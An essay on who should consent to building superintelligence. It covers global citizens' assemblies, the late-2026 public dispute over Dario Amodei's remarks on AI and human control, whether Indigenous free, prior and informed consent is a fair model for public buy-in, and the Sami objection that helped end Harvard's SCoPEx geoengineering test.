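### An assembly for humanity

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) for a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

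On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and made the same promise. Landemore and Tang, whose essay followed these statements, think the race will continue anyway, because the companies are competing with each other and so are their governments. Companies and officials in America resist regulation by saying that China would win, so the race between countries gives the companies an excuse to keep racing each other.

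They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable of Rousseau's. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two countries each get 4 if both slow down, a country that races gets 3 whatever the other does, and a country that slows down alone gets nothing. Slowing down is then the better bet for a country only if it is more than 75 percent sure that the other will do the same. If both countries are that confident in each other, nobody has to force them to slow down.

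Landemore and Tang say that such confidence requires verification and a witness all sides believe. The evaluators could provide some verification, but the companies would hire them and define the risk thresholds, which is unlikely to reassure Beijing. A body independent of both governments might do better.

The proposal depends on the race being a stag hunt, in which all the hunters prefer the stag. If a government would rather win than share a safe slowdown, racing is its best choice even when it trusts its rival completely, and no witness can change that. Trump's remark suggests that at least one leader has that preference. Landemore and Tang could reply that he would think differently if he took the danger of extinction seriously. That may be true, but then persuading him of the danger has to come before the assembly.

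It is also uncertain whether an assembly's verdict would count as public buy-in. If organisers drew 1,000 people by lot from the whole world, about 350 would come from India and China and about 40 from the United States. This would be a far better sample of individual opinion than an American poll. Indigenous people make up around 6 percent of humanity, so they would have about 60 seats. But they belong to thousands of peoples, and none of the 60 would have authority to consent for their own people.

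Landemore had published a more detailed plan of her own in August. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposed three stages, so that a short deadline would not leave the public with nothing:

1. AI companies would use their chatbots, some of which already have around a billion monthly users, to ask people what AI should do and what it should never do. This could produce a draft statement of principles within months.
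2. Participants from around the world would debate the draft with one another online, with AI moderators.
3. Countries would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, would then approve, amend or replace the earlier results.

She acknowledges that the first stage has weaknesses, because people who use chatbots are not a fair sample of humanity and the chatbots are not neutral. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 AI models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any of those societies. The final document would have no legal force. She hopes governments would come to treat it like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but many people cite.

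She defends starting anyway on the grounds that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected this without throwing the constitutions out. That is a reasonable defence of a flawed process for choosing principles, since people can revise principles. It is a much weaker defence of a flawed process for approving superintelligence, because the people left out might have no later chance to correct the decision.

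The tools for a global assembly exist. Organisers ran an online pilot alongside the UN climate conference in 2021. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that a larger assembly was being set up, initially to discuss climate. But nobody has yet given such an assembly power over anything governments and companies badly want to do.

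### The argument over Amodei

The question of who should decide had become a public dispute by 25 November 2026, when Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills also cited Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said there would be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they decided worse. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had spoken in favor of human control without naming Anthropic.

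Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that gains in efficiency or security would never justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He also accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning, according to Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address his earlier remarks.

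According to a summary by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), Amodei distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposed, and AI carrying out particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wanted limits on AI that develops its own successors, and thought that society, governments, companies and individuals should make such decisions together.

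Taken at face value, this strongly endorses something like public buy-in. If legitimacy matters more than efficiency, a company cannot justify building superintelligence just by showing that the results would be good. The journalist Garrison Lovely drew that conclusion a day later and used it to criticize Amodei in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026). Lovely argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build the technology at all, and that Amodei has already made this decision for everyone else. "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance," Lovely writes. Torres (2026) had made a similar complaint about AI companies in September, in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*.

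Lovely's best evidence is about timing. Amodei told CBS in September that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, but that it would be "the work of years". He has also written that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If he is right about both, the technology will probably arrive before the democratic process meant to govern it. In the consultations they have held so far, companies have asked how AI should behave and taken its existence for granted. In one of these, about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for Anthropic's model Claude.

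Lovely's prediction about how people would vote is less certain. He asked Amodei whether the public of any country would choose to build a technology designed to replace its labour. American polls suggest that Americans would currently say no, but superintelligence can also be described as a technology for curing diseases. Mentioning safety evaluation seems to have changed the answers considerably last September, so a government that wanted a yes might well find a question that produced one.

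The dispute then moved to whether voters should decide at all. On 30 November the conservative website Townhall published *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026), which presents Amodei as admitting that "no one" elected him and explaining why that is acceptable. This need not contradict his post, because "democratic processes" can mean regulation by elected politicians as well as a direct vote. Democracies rarely hold referendums on new technologies. Nobody voted on whether to build the internet, for example, and few people think this made it illegitimate.

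An election bundles many issues together, which weakens the view that Americans have already had their say on superintelligence by electing a government that allows the companies to continue. A party could win 55 percent of the vote because of its tax policy while 58 percent of the country, including many of its own supporters, opposed superintelligence. The result would give the government authority to decide whether to permit superintelligence, just as it has authority over most other things, but it would not be evidence that the public had agreed.

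## Whether the comparison misreads Indigenous consent

Suppose an American referendum did show that the public had agreed to superintelligence. A campaigner might say that this was the right test, and add that international law already requires consent before anyone dams an Indigenous people's river. A critic could answer that the campaigner has free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) backwards, for these reasons:

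1. Distinct peoples hold FPIC against the decisions of a larger society.
2. Its purpose is to limit what that society's majority may decide for them.
3. Majority approval satisfies the demand for public buy-in.
4. A norm that limits majority decisions cannot support a test that a majority decision satisfies.

Therefore, the critic concludes, anyone who appeals to FPIC in support of public buy-in has misread it.

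If the critic is right, the comparison no longer supports public buy-in, but buy-in could still be a good idea for ordinary democratic reasons.

### Other peoples with self-determination

The first premise describes the UN Declaration accurately. The best objection to it is that FPIC rests on self-determination, a right that other peoples also have. In the working paper by Daes and Eide, Eide reported that lawyers disagreed about who holds this right but generally accepted that colonies, occupied populations and "the population as a whole of sovereign States" do. So Kenyans and Americans are each a people in law. According to the 2018 UN Human Rights Council study, self-determination gave peoples and nations in general the freedom to accept or refuse other people's plans.

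But a national population normally exercises self-determination through its own state, by electing a parliament that can forbid what the population dislikes. Indigenous peoples need a separate right because they live under states that others designed and usually control. The first premise therefore still holds as a statement of law. However, the objection does show that a national public might appeal to the same principle when someone else makes decisions for it.

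### Limiting majorities as a purpose or an effect

The second premise is weaker. UN bodies base FPIC mainly on self-determination. A people can keep the right even where it is the majority, which would not be true if the right existed only to restrain majorities.

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) protects Indigenous peoples from harmful projects, but its purpose is to let them decide what happens on their land. They can therefore use it against a national majority as well as a mining company.

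The critic can repair the premise by saying that limiting what a majority may decide for an Indigenous people is one of FPIC's effects, rather than its purpose. That may be enough for the argument, but it makes it harder to object to using FPIC on a majority's behalf. Such a use would be perverse if the whole point of FPIC were to restrain majorities, but if the point is that a people should control its own affairs, a majority could appeal to it too, provided somebody else was deciding the majority's affairs.

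Rollo (2018), in *Imperious Temptations*, makes a related argument about Canada. He treats Indigenous consent as a requirement of democratic legitimacy, and thinks it includes the right of affected parties to refuse decisions they do not want. He therefore sees FPIC as part of democracy and not simply a restriction on it.

### Why a higher threshold does not help

Campaigners have two objections to the third premise. One is that the Future of Life Institute also requires scientific consensus before the ban is lifted, so majority approval alone would never be enough.

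That protects people who worry about safety. But the scientists only have to agree that development will be safe and controllable, so requiring their agreement does not protect someone who thinks that even a safe superintelligence would be wrong, perhaps because it would leave people with nothing worthwhile to do. Once the scientists agree, the public's approval is enough for development to go ahead.

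The other objection is that "strong" buy-in may mean more than a bare majority, but a higher threshold doesn't bring the test much closer to FPIC. The five thousand people in the imaginary valley are 0.05 percent of their country, so their votes alone could stop a proposal only if the threshold were above 99.95 percent. Any other five thousand voters, such as employees of a rival company, could then stop a proposal too. FPIC can protect a very small people without giving every group of that size the same power, because it depends on who the people are and how the measure affects them.

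Campaigners could also say that buy-in requires the agreement of particular groups. The Statement allows this reading, which would make the third premise false. But the poll they published counted individuals, and most readers will take "public buy-in" to mean something a poll or referendum can measure.

### Borrowing the standards

The fourth premise conflates two different claims. Under FPIC, a majority's approval is not sufficient for the dam, while under the Statement, it is necessary for superintelligence. Someone can believe both. Many constitutions require a majority to pass a law but do not let a majority pass one that abolishes freedom of religion.

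So the norm and the test are consistent, but this does not yet show that the norm supports the test. A ban on smoking in aircraft is also consistent with public buy-in, but it gives nobody a reason to want public buy-in. The campaigner still has to find something in FPIC that counts in favour of asking the public.

One candidate is the set of standards named in "free, prior and informed consent". Anyone's decision can meet them, and "informed consent" was already a term in American medical law in 1957, half a century before the UN Declaration. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) collects criteria for valid consent from law, philosophy and computing, and none of the criteria mentions peoples or land. The person must express her consent and act without coercion. She must be fit to decide, pay attention, and have true and complete beliefs about what she is agreeing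 to. Whoever asks for her consent must not mislead her or have her in their power.

Whyte (2020), in *Sciences of Consent*, also treats FPIC as "one example" of a wider norm in the ethics of science, under which peoples may consent to or refuse actions by others that affect them. Whyte is a Potawatomi philosopher, so outsiders are not the only ones who see a general principle in FPIC.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes applying such standards to the general public. Websites ask users to consent to the collection of their data, but research finds that users are neither informed nor in control when they click "accept". The paper would replace some of these clicks with "consent assemblies", in which small groups of ordinary people deliberate and decide on everyone's behalf.

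The standards would also improve a vote on superintelligence. To be prior, the vote would have to come before the company started building the system, when stopping was still easy. To be informed, voters would need a source of facts other than the companies, which might be difficult because many voters would ask a chatbot made by one of those companies. FPIC also requires separate consent to each phase, so approval of a prototype in a sealed laboratory would not count as permission to connect it to the power grid.

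All this establishes when a person's "yes" is real consent, but not whether it binds anyone else. A patient's informed consent to an operation doesn't permit the surgeon to operate on her brother. Likewise, if nine million people give real consent to superintelligence and one million refuse, the one million still haven't consented.

Singh recounts Hanna Pitkin's criticism of John Locke, who based government on the consent of individuals and then held that anyone who lives in a country has tacitly consented. Pitkin thought this made the notion of consent empty, because people who refuse are governed exactly like people who agree. Anaya made a related point about Indigenous peoples, which the UN study repeats. Their consent is not "a freestanding device of legitimation", because it gets its force from the rights behind it.

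A campaigner who uses only the standards of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) could take the same standards from medicine. For FPIC to add anything, the comparison has to involve the Indigenous peoples who hold the right.

### The public as the consenting community

Suppose a mining company wants to dig in the valley. The people meet in an assembly under their own laws, which happen to require a majority, and vote 52 percent to 48 to refuse. The company cannot complain of majority tyranny. Nor has anyone violated the FPIC of the 48 percent who wanted the mine, because the people decide as a whole.

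In the case of superintelligence, an AI company takes the place of the mining company, and the public takes the place of the valley people. A few thousand employees and investors want to build something that could transform everyone else's lives, and they have not asked everyone else. If the public holds a vote, the majority wins only because that is how the public makes up its mind, and the company is the party the vote restrains.

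This is the most serious objection to the critic's argument, because the fourth premise uses "majority" in two senses. FPIC limits a majority of outsiders who want to decide for a people, while the majority that gives or refuses public buy-in is made up of members of the community whose future is at stake. A norm that stops outsiders from deciding for a community could well support a test in which the community decides for itself.

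Critics of the AI companies often describe them as outsiders of this kind. Torres complains that they released their systems "without our permission or consent". He also recalls that Sam Altman once talked of letting people elect representatives to a governance board, since Altman would otherwise wonder why others got to decide what happened to him. Fernando Marani of New York University told an event on AI and Indigenous communities, which Spotted Elk covered for the Indigenous news outlet ICT, that those who hold power "are not governments, but the private sector". Anaya noted that Indigenous peoples usually have less money, information and political influence than the companies that consult them. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of most citizens compared with a large AI company.

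Indian law already gives ordinary communities something similar. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) explains that the state needs the village assembly's consent to acquire land in Scheduled Areas, regions with large tribal populations. To acquire land for a private company, it needs the consent of 80 percent of the affected families. These families need not be Indigenous, and up to a fifth of them can refuse and still lose their land. The law counts only affected families rather than the whole electorate, most of whom might approve of a factory because it would not be built on their land.

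The comparison is limited because an AI company is not really an outsider in its own country. Its staff can vote, it is subject to the country's laws, and parliament could close it down. The valley people normally have no such power over the mining company, which is a large part of why they need FPIC. A national public that dislikes superintelligence may need different politicians more than a new right. Campaigners can fairly reply that demanding a ban is how a public tries to get its politicians to use the power they have.

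The procedure also has to be the community's own. The company planning the Coastal GasLink pipeline across northern British Columbia signed agreements with elected First Nation councils along the route, including several Wet'suwet'en councils. Wet'suwet'en hereditary chiefs, who claim authority over the wider territory under their own law, refused consent, and in early 2020 their supporters blocked railways across Canada. The company could not settle who had the better claim to speak for the Wet'suwet'en by choosing those who said yes. For the same reason, neither an AI company's millions of subscriptions nor a campaign group's own poll can establish whether the public consents to superintelligence. A parliament or a properly called referendum has a much better claim to speak for a country.

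### Four cases

How far this objection goes depends on who is deciding for whom.

Leaving everyone else aside for the moment, the comparison with FPIC works well for a company and the public of its own country, and the critic is wrong to call it a misreading. If 58 percent vote against superintelligence, the company is in the position of the mining company after the assembly has refused. If 58 percent vote in favour, it has roughly what the mining company has after the assembly accepts its terms, as long as the vote was free, prior and informed.

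Suppose that nine million of a country's ten million people approve of superintelligence, and the company wants to put a data centre on an Indigenous nation's land and cool it with water from the nation's river. Here the majority is an outsider deciding for another community, so its approval is no substitute for the nation's consent. A campaigner who relied on free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) against the company has to respect it in this case too, even if the nation's refusal delays something that most of the country wants.

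If the public turned down superintelligence, newspapers would probably call it democracy. Indigenous refusal tends to be described differently. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Distinguishing consent from veto in an era of reconciliation* points out that politicians call it a "veto" when Indigenous peoples refuse a project on their territory, though nobody uses that word when someone refuses to let another person build on her property.

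Suppose that Americans approve of superintelligence and the rest of the world does not. Uruguay has about 0.04 percent of the world's population, which is close to the valley people's share of their country. An American majority would be outsiders to Uruguayans, just as the nine million are outsiders to the valley people. So the argument that defended majority approval within a country counts against it when the danger extends beyond that country. If each national public is a people with a right to decide its own future, Americans need more than their own consent to build it.

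Taken literally, this would let any one of the 193 members of the United Nations stop superintelligence by refusing. Few campaigners ask for that, and FPIC may not support it either. According to Anaya, even Indigenous peoples have no right "to unilaterally impose their will on States" that act legitimately in the public interest. A more modest version, based on his sliding scale, would require the American government to seek other countries' agreement in good faith. Because the possible harm is so severe, there would be a strong presumption against going ahead without that agreement. Even this more modest version requires far more than an American referendum could provide.

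The last case is a world vote in which seven billion people approve and one billion, spread thinly across every country, refuse. If humanity is the community, the one billion are like the 48 percent in the valley, and FPIC gives them no right to stop the rest.

The model that Dong and colleagues propose helps to show why it matters that they are scattered. Suppose there are ten possible policies on AI, and a quarter of the voters find one of them, policy X, unacceptable. Under the paper's basic rule for minorities, these voters can block X only if there are at least eight policies (more than 75 percent) that every one of them prefers to X. If they all rank X ninth and agree on which policy is worst, there are eight such policies and they can block it. If they all rank X ninth but split evenly between two policies as the worst, there are only seven, so they can't block X even though each voter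 ranks it as low as before.

Humanity is hard to treat as a community, however, because it has no parliament and Eide did not list it among the holders of self-determination. A billion refusers are also unlikely to all be unconnected individuals. Some may be Uruguayans whose parliament has voted no, or members of an Indigenous nation that has refused through its own institutions. They would then have a claim as a people, which a worldwide count of individuals would not record.

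### When the risk falls on everyone alike

Under Anaya's test, a state owes Indigenous peoples a special consultation when a measure affects them in ways it does not affect others. Human extinction would kill everyone, so FPIC seems not to apply to the danger that most worries the Statement's signatories. That would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to use FPIC against superintelligence.

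The test still gives a sensible answer within a single country. If a risk is the same for everyone, no group needs a special procedure, and the decision belongs to the public as a whole. This is roughly the Statement's demand, but the argument for it now rests on ordinary democracy.

Anaya's test gives the wrong answer when applied between countries. He designed it for people who live under the same state, where those who do not get a special procedure can at least vote. Uruguayans have no vote in American elections, so no ordinary process represents them. They could complain about being left out even if they faced exactly the same danger as Americans. The test therefore does not show that a risk to the whole world requires nobody else's consent.

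Many effects of AI also vary from one group to another. Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organisation, says that AI depends on minerals, land, water and electricity, and that the damage often happens far from where people use AI. A speaker at a United Nations meeting said that companies and others take Indigenous peoples' data without their consent, and that surveillance may affect them disproportionately. A nation could therefore have a right of consent over a mine, a data centre or an archive of its elders' recordings. Refusing any of these would not usually stop superintelligence, because a developer could often find the copper, the site or the data elsewhere.

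A less obvious case is a superintelligence that turns out well for most people but gradually destroys a small people's way of life. It might run schools, courts and land registries according to ideas it had learned mostly from larger cultures. Everyone would live under the same system, but only some would lose their language and law to it. This resembles Anaya's land law example. Those people might see the danger long before the engineers did, so a developer is poorly placed to say the risk is the same for everyone.

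### Whether borrowing the term weakens the right

Indigenous peoples and their advocates already use FPIC in debates about AI. In September 2026, an article in the UN's magazine, UN Chronicle, called for AI policies to build FPIC into the design, deployment, evaluation and revision of AI (United Nations, 2026). Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park, who wrote it (United Nations University, *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*, 2026), also wanted institutions to ask who "has the power to say no". The panellists in Spotted Elk's report said tribes and nations could use FPIC to assert control over their data and influence how AI develops.

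If campaigners said that AI also needed the free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) of the general public, a government could exploit the confusion. A ministry might survey the country, find 60 percent in favour, and tell a First Nation that it had already obtained FPIC. Loose wording in some writing on AI makes this easier. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* describes the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on genetic resources, as requiring the consent of "all stakeholders", although the stakeholders it names are Indigenous peoples and local communities. Stakeholders in general can expect to be heard, but they seldom have a right to refuse. UN Indigenous bodies object to the phrase "Indigenous Peoples and local communities" for much the same reason.

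In Canada, the IRPP researchers blame the lack of a shared understanding of FPIC for frustration, conflict and growing distrust over pipelines and dams. As the federal government starts a new set of national projects, Buttle (2025) likewise warns that the general population and Indigenous peoples do not see consent "through the same lens". It would hardly help to add another meaning, in which a national majority could give FPIC.

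Daes's half of the working paper suggests another danger, that powerful groups might claim the right too. She considered what would happen if Afrikaners, who had ruled South Africa under apartheid, claimed special rights to their land. She argued that one would first have to decide whether they were Indigenous, and that citing their lack of such rights as evidence would be circular. Campaigners could make a similar mistake by concluding that the public is the kind of group that holds FPIC just because nobody asked it about superintelligence.

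Outsiders can also use Indigenous peoples as evidence in an argument about something else. Kyle Whyte describes this in *Indigeneity in Geoengineering Discourses*, an essay that grew partly out of a 2010 workshop on solar geoengineering. People there seemed to him to want to know what Indigenous acceptance would imply for their own positions for or against it. He argues that such discussions can hide what Indigenous peoples have been demanding for generations, such as respect for their treaties. An AI campaign that praised FPIC but took no interest in mines or pipelines would deserve this criticism.

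The borrowed version may also be too narrow. Rollo warns Canadian institutions against imposing "parochial standards" of FPIC on Indigenous peoples. In *Sciences of Consent*, Whyte writes that some Indigenous traditions think of consent more as a quality of the responsibilities people have towards each other, animals and water than as a right. A scientist working in such a tradition needs consent throughout an inquiry, because without it the work does not count as science. A single yes-or-no vote on a finished proposal leaves most of this out.

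Still, no government seems to have used the campaign against superintelligence to weaken FPIC. Courts and legislatures in Canada have limited it without drawing on that campaign. Loose language has probably done the most damage when officials put Indigenous peoples and other groups in the same legal category, which a comparison in an essay does not do. The comparison might even do some good, because someone who resents an AI company deciding her future may find it easier to see why an Indigenous nation resents a mining company doing the same. The UN study itself calls withholding consent a potentially "positive mechanism for democratic and inclusive governance".

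Campaigners can also easily avoid this risk by using a different name. *The Right to AI* (2025) proposes a collective right to shape the objectives, data practices and risk thresholds of AI systems. The paper calls this a "power right" because it would let people guide how AI develops, whereas a right to an explanation only lets someone find out what a system did to her. The proposed right would give campaigners much of what they want from FPIC and take nothing from Indigenous peoples. "Public consent", the phrase Hardin used when the Statement was launched, would also work.

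### What survives

A narrower version of the critic's argument holds. FPIC cannot justify a majority accepting superintelligence on behalf of a people that has refused it through its own institutions. But it is not a misreading to cite FPIC for the principle that a company should not impose something momentous on a community without the community's agreement, or to hold that agreement to FPIC's standards.

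FPIC is therefore a better precedent for a public's refusal than for its approval. If Americans vote no, the company has to stop, and their vote exposes no other community to the danger. Some people elsewhere may wait longer for a cure, but FPIC never included a right to make others build things. If Americans vote yes, they also accept the danger for people who had no part in the vote. Somebody would still have to ask for the consent of the Uruguayans and of the nation whose river cools the data centre.

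## Indigenous consent to technologies that affect everyone

Most disputes about free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) concern projects in a fixed location, such as a mine or a dam. The effects of superintelligence would spread beyond the place where a company built it. Indigenous peoples have already faced a few other technologies whose effects spread this way. In the best-documented case, an Indigenous organisation helped stop a scientific experiment, partly by arguing that the whole world would have to agree to it first.

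### A balloon over Kiruna

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. One method would spread tiny particles through the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. To study how such particles would behave, Frank Keutsch and David Keith of Harvard University designed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), in which a balloon about 12 miles up would release a little calcium carbonate. Keutsch compared the amount to what a Boeing 747 emits in less than a minute, as Dunleavy reported in *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice* (2021).

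The first flight, planned for June 2021, would only have tested the equipment, without releasing any particles. It was due to leave from Esrange, a launch site near Kiruna in northern Sweden. The site belongs to the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation and had already launched hundreds of balloons. Esrange is in Sápmi, the homeland of the Sami, but nobody had consulted them. *Dimming the midnight sun?* (Oksanen, 2023) reports that the Saami Council, which represents Sami organisations in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, heard about the flight only that February, from two groups that campaign against geoengineering.

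On 24 February the Council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the project's advisory committee to demand that it cancel the flight. Five weeks later the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight. According to The Harvard Crimson, the corporation said it had decided this "in agreement with Harvard" after talking to experts and stakeholders. *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change* (Risse, 2023) says instead that the Swedish government ordered the cancellation.

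The advisory committee promised to consult the Council about any future flight in its region, but the Council wanted to discuss geoengineering itself. In June it asked Harvard to shut down the whole project, in a letter that 35 other Indigenous groups signed.

Harvard had still not replied in public by August 2023. Keith left for the University of Chicago that year, and in late 2023 the research team told the project's advisory committee that it intended to suspend the project (SCoPEx Advisory Committee, 2024). Harvard announced the project's end in March 2024. Keith blamed critical news coverage and pressure from climate activists, according to Frumkin and Peng in *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*.

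The Sami probably deserve much of the credit for stopping the flight. Keith said in 2022 that "if it is Harvard against indigenous peoples, we can't proceed". Their role in ending the project is less clear, because almost three years passed before it ended, and one of its leaders left during that time. Harvard also continued its other research on solar geoengineering, which the Council had wanted to stop everywhere.

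### What the Council objected to

The Saami Council's February 2021 letter, *SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation in Kiruna*, and its June 2021 letter, *Indigenous Peoples call on Harvard to shut down the SCoPEx project*, do not mention FPIC or the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The Council mostly used other arguments, only some of which were about the Sami. Tom Goldtooth of the Indigenous Environmental Network cited both FPIC and the Declaration at an online event in June 2021, and Oksanen treats the affair as a possible precedent for FPIC.

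| Objection | Letter | On whose behalf | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard had not entered into "any dialogue" with the Sami | February | The Sami | Consulting them before agreeing to a flight |
| The advisory committee had no members from Sweden | February | The Swedish public | Giving Swedes a part in the decision |
| No solar geoengineering "in or above our lands, territories and skies" | June | The Indigenous signatories | Flying somewhere else |
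| Manipulating the climate contradicts their understanding of how to live with nature | June | The Indigenous signatories | Giving up the technology |
| Tests in the Arctic could disrupt monsoons that two billion people depend on | June | People in Africa and Asia | Evidence that this would not happen |
| Nobody should develop the technology without "full, global consensus" | February | Humanity | Agreement from the whole world |

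The Council could have said more about how the technology might affect the Sami in particular. Neither letter mentions reindeer, although Oksanen describes how winter thaws already leave layers of ice that keep the animals from their food. A technology that changed northern winters might therefore affect herders in ways that other Swedes would not feel, and the usual test for consulting an Indigenous people separately is whether they would be affected differently from others.

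The planned flight would have had no such effect. The Council had anticipated this point, arguing that the flight could not be treated in isolation because its purpose was to make a later release of particles possible. That fits the UN experts' view that talks should begin while a project is still being designed. Oksanen adds that Indigenous peoples have learned from experience to object early, because once a company has spent a lot of money, it uses the expense as a reason to continue.

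This argument is hard to limit, though. If a harmless step towards a dangerous technology needs consent, a computer model of the stratosphere might too. The climate scientist Ken Caldeira told Dunleavy that stopping harmless experiments would set "a very dangerous precedent". One limit would be to require consent only for steps that use a people's land, sky or knowledge, which would cover the balloon but not the computer model.

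The objection about living with nature is the hardest to classify. It comes from a particular people's way of life, and the signatories used the language of self-determination when they wrote that the technology was not part of "our chosen future". But the Sami share the sky with everyone else, so they cannot choose a future without a dimmed sun unless the rest of the world gives up dimming it too.

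In June the signatories also rejected solar geoengineering "in any ecosystems anywhere". Other Indigenous peoples might disagree. On Australia's Great Barrier Reef, researchers sprayed sea water into the air to test whether brighter clouds could protect the coral from heat. Oksanen reports that they had the consent of the Manduburra, an Indigenous organisation representing the area's traditional owners, who sent an observer and welcomed a method that "uses no chemicals". Making the June letter's demand a rule would override the Manduburra's decision about their own sea. Under FPIC, the Sami can refuse a flight over Sápmi and the Manduburra can agree to the spraying.

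The ETC Group, one of the organisations that had alerted the Saami Council, condemned the reef experiment without mentioning the Manduburra's consent. Oksanen concludes that FPIC seems to matter to the ETC Group only when Indigenous people agree with the group.

The demand for "full, global consensus" is much stricter than FPIC or the public buy-in that campaigners want for superintelligence. In diplomacy, consensus usually means that no government formally objects. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 14 percent. Oksanen thinks the Council may have "overplayed their hand" by setting a standard that nobody could meet, because governments might then leave it out of later talks. The Council could reply that such a standard is appropriate for a technology that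 might irreversibly harm everyone. Signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* could make the same argument, but they chose a lower standard.

### Engaging with a refusal

Kyle Whyte had warned about this kind of dispute in a 2012 essay. In its abstract, reproduced in Turtle Talk's *Kyle Whyte on Indigenous Peoples and Solar Radiation Management*, he makes two complaints about how people were discussing consent to geoengineering research.

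One of Whyte's criticisms was that the few existing proposals would have brought Indigenous peoples in after scientists had planned the research, or even started it. "Consent or dissent after the fact is meaningless," Whyte wrote. The SCoPEx team repeated this mistake, originally planning to invite public comment only once the tests that released particles began. Whyte wanted Indigenous peoples to help design the consent process, and wanted researchers to treat them as sovereigns of their territories.

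Whyte also objected to the argument that research is the lesser of two evils. Defenders of the research say that geoengineering is risky but uncontrolled warming would be worse, so scientists should find out whether it works. If they are right, anyone who refuses seems to be choosing a catastrophe, and asking for their consent seems like a formality. Whyte thought people had used similar arguments throughout history to silence Indigenous peoples. Research may really be the lesser evil, but the argument can justify ignoring almost any refusal, and the people who want to go ahead are usually the ones who estimate how bad each option would be. The claim that America must build superintelligence before China does has the same form.

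Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, asked how much it should matter to his university that the objections came from Indigenous peoples. He argues that cutting emissions is expensive for people alive now and mostly benefits people born later, while solar geoengineering mainly benefits the generation that uses it. Only people alive now can take part in the decision, so they are likely to favour themselves. Risse thinks the best substitute for consulting future generations is to hear the whole range of human views about nature, and especially Indigenous views, because they differ most from the outlook that caused the climate crisis.

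But he supports continuing the research. He thinks Harvard should have told the Council it respectfully disagreed, found another site, and given Indigenous thought a larger place in its teaching and decisions. Anyone who argues for the research also takes on a duty to help prevent governments and companies from using it as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels.

Risse's argument supports giving Indigenous peoples a voice but not a right to refuse. He values what they know about living with nature, and his argument would apply equally to any other group with a long and very different experience of it. Finding another site respects the refusal of a flight over Sápmi. If somebody deployed the technology, however, changing the site would not help the Sami, because they would live under the same dimmed sky wherever the aircraft took off.

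Oksanen suggests that scientists begin the conversation differently, by recognising that Sami herders have been cooling the planet slightly without meaning to. By directing where their reindeer graze, the herders have helped keep shrubs and trees from spreading across the tundra, and open snow reflects more sunlight than forest does. He argues that the scientists' own ideas might then meet with more interest.

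### Why this refusal worked

In *Indigeneity in Geoengineering Discourses* (2018), Whyte predicted that anyone able to propose geoengineering would not need Indigenous support. He thought Indigenous peoples were unlikely to be among the groups that could oppose it with political force. Three years later, the Saami Council helped to stop a flight planned by one of the richest universities in the world. According to Oksanen, this was effectively the kind of veto that Indigenous peoples have sought for decades, without success, against mines and similar projects.

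The Council achieved this without going to court. Keith's remark about a "public battle" suggests that Harvard was worried about its reputation, and the university lost relatively little by calling off a test flight. Wind power companies have behaved differently. At Fosen in Norway, the owners built 151 turbines on Sami reindeer pastures and kept them running after the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the licences violated the herders' right to their culture. Many environmental groups supported the Sami against Harvard but favour wind power in the north.

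The Arctic Ice Project, an American non-profit, wanted to slow the melting of sea ice by covering it with tiny reflective glass beads. Residents of Utqiaġvik in Alaska, including Iñupiat, opposed it for years. The project closed in early 2025 because the beads might harm marine life. Chitty (2026), in *Arctic Climate Interventions*, believes the residents' resistance "certainly influenced" the decision, but notes that this took a decade.

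Neither case is very encouraging for an Indigenous nation that wants to refuse part of the AI industry. Harvard and the Arctic Ice Project depended on donors and goodwill and stood to make little money from the experiments, whereas an AI company that has spent billions of dollars on a data centre is more like the owners of the wind farm.

### When one community agrees

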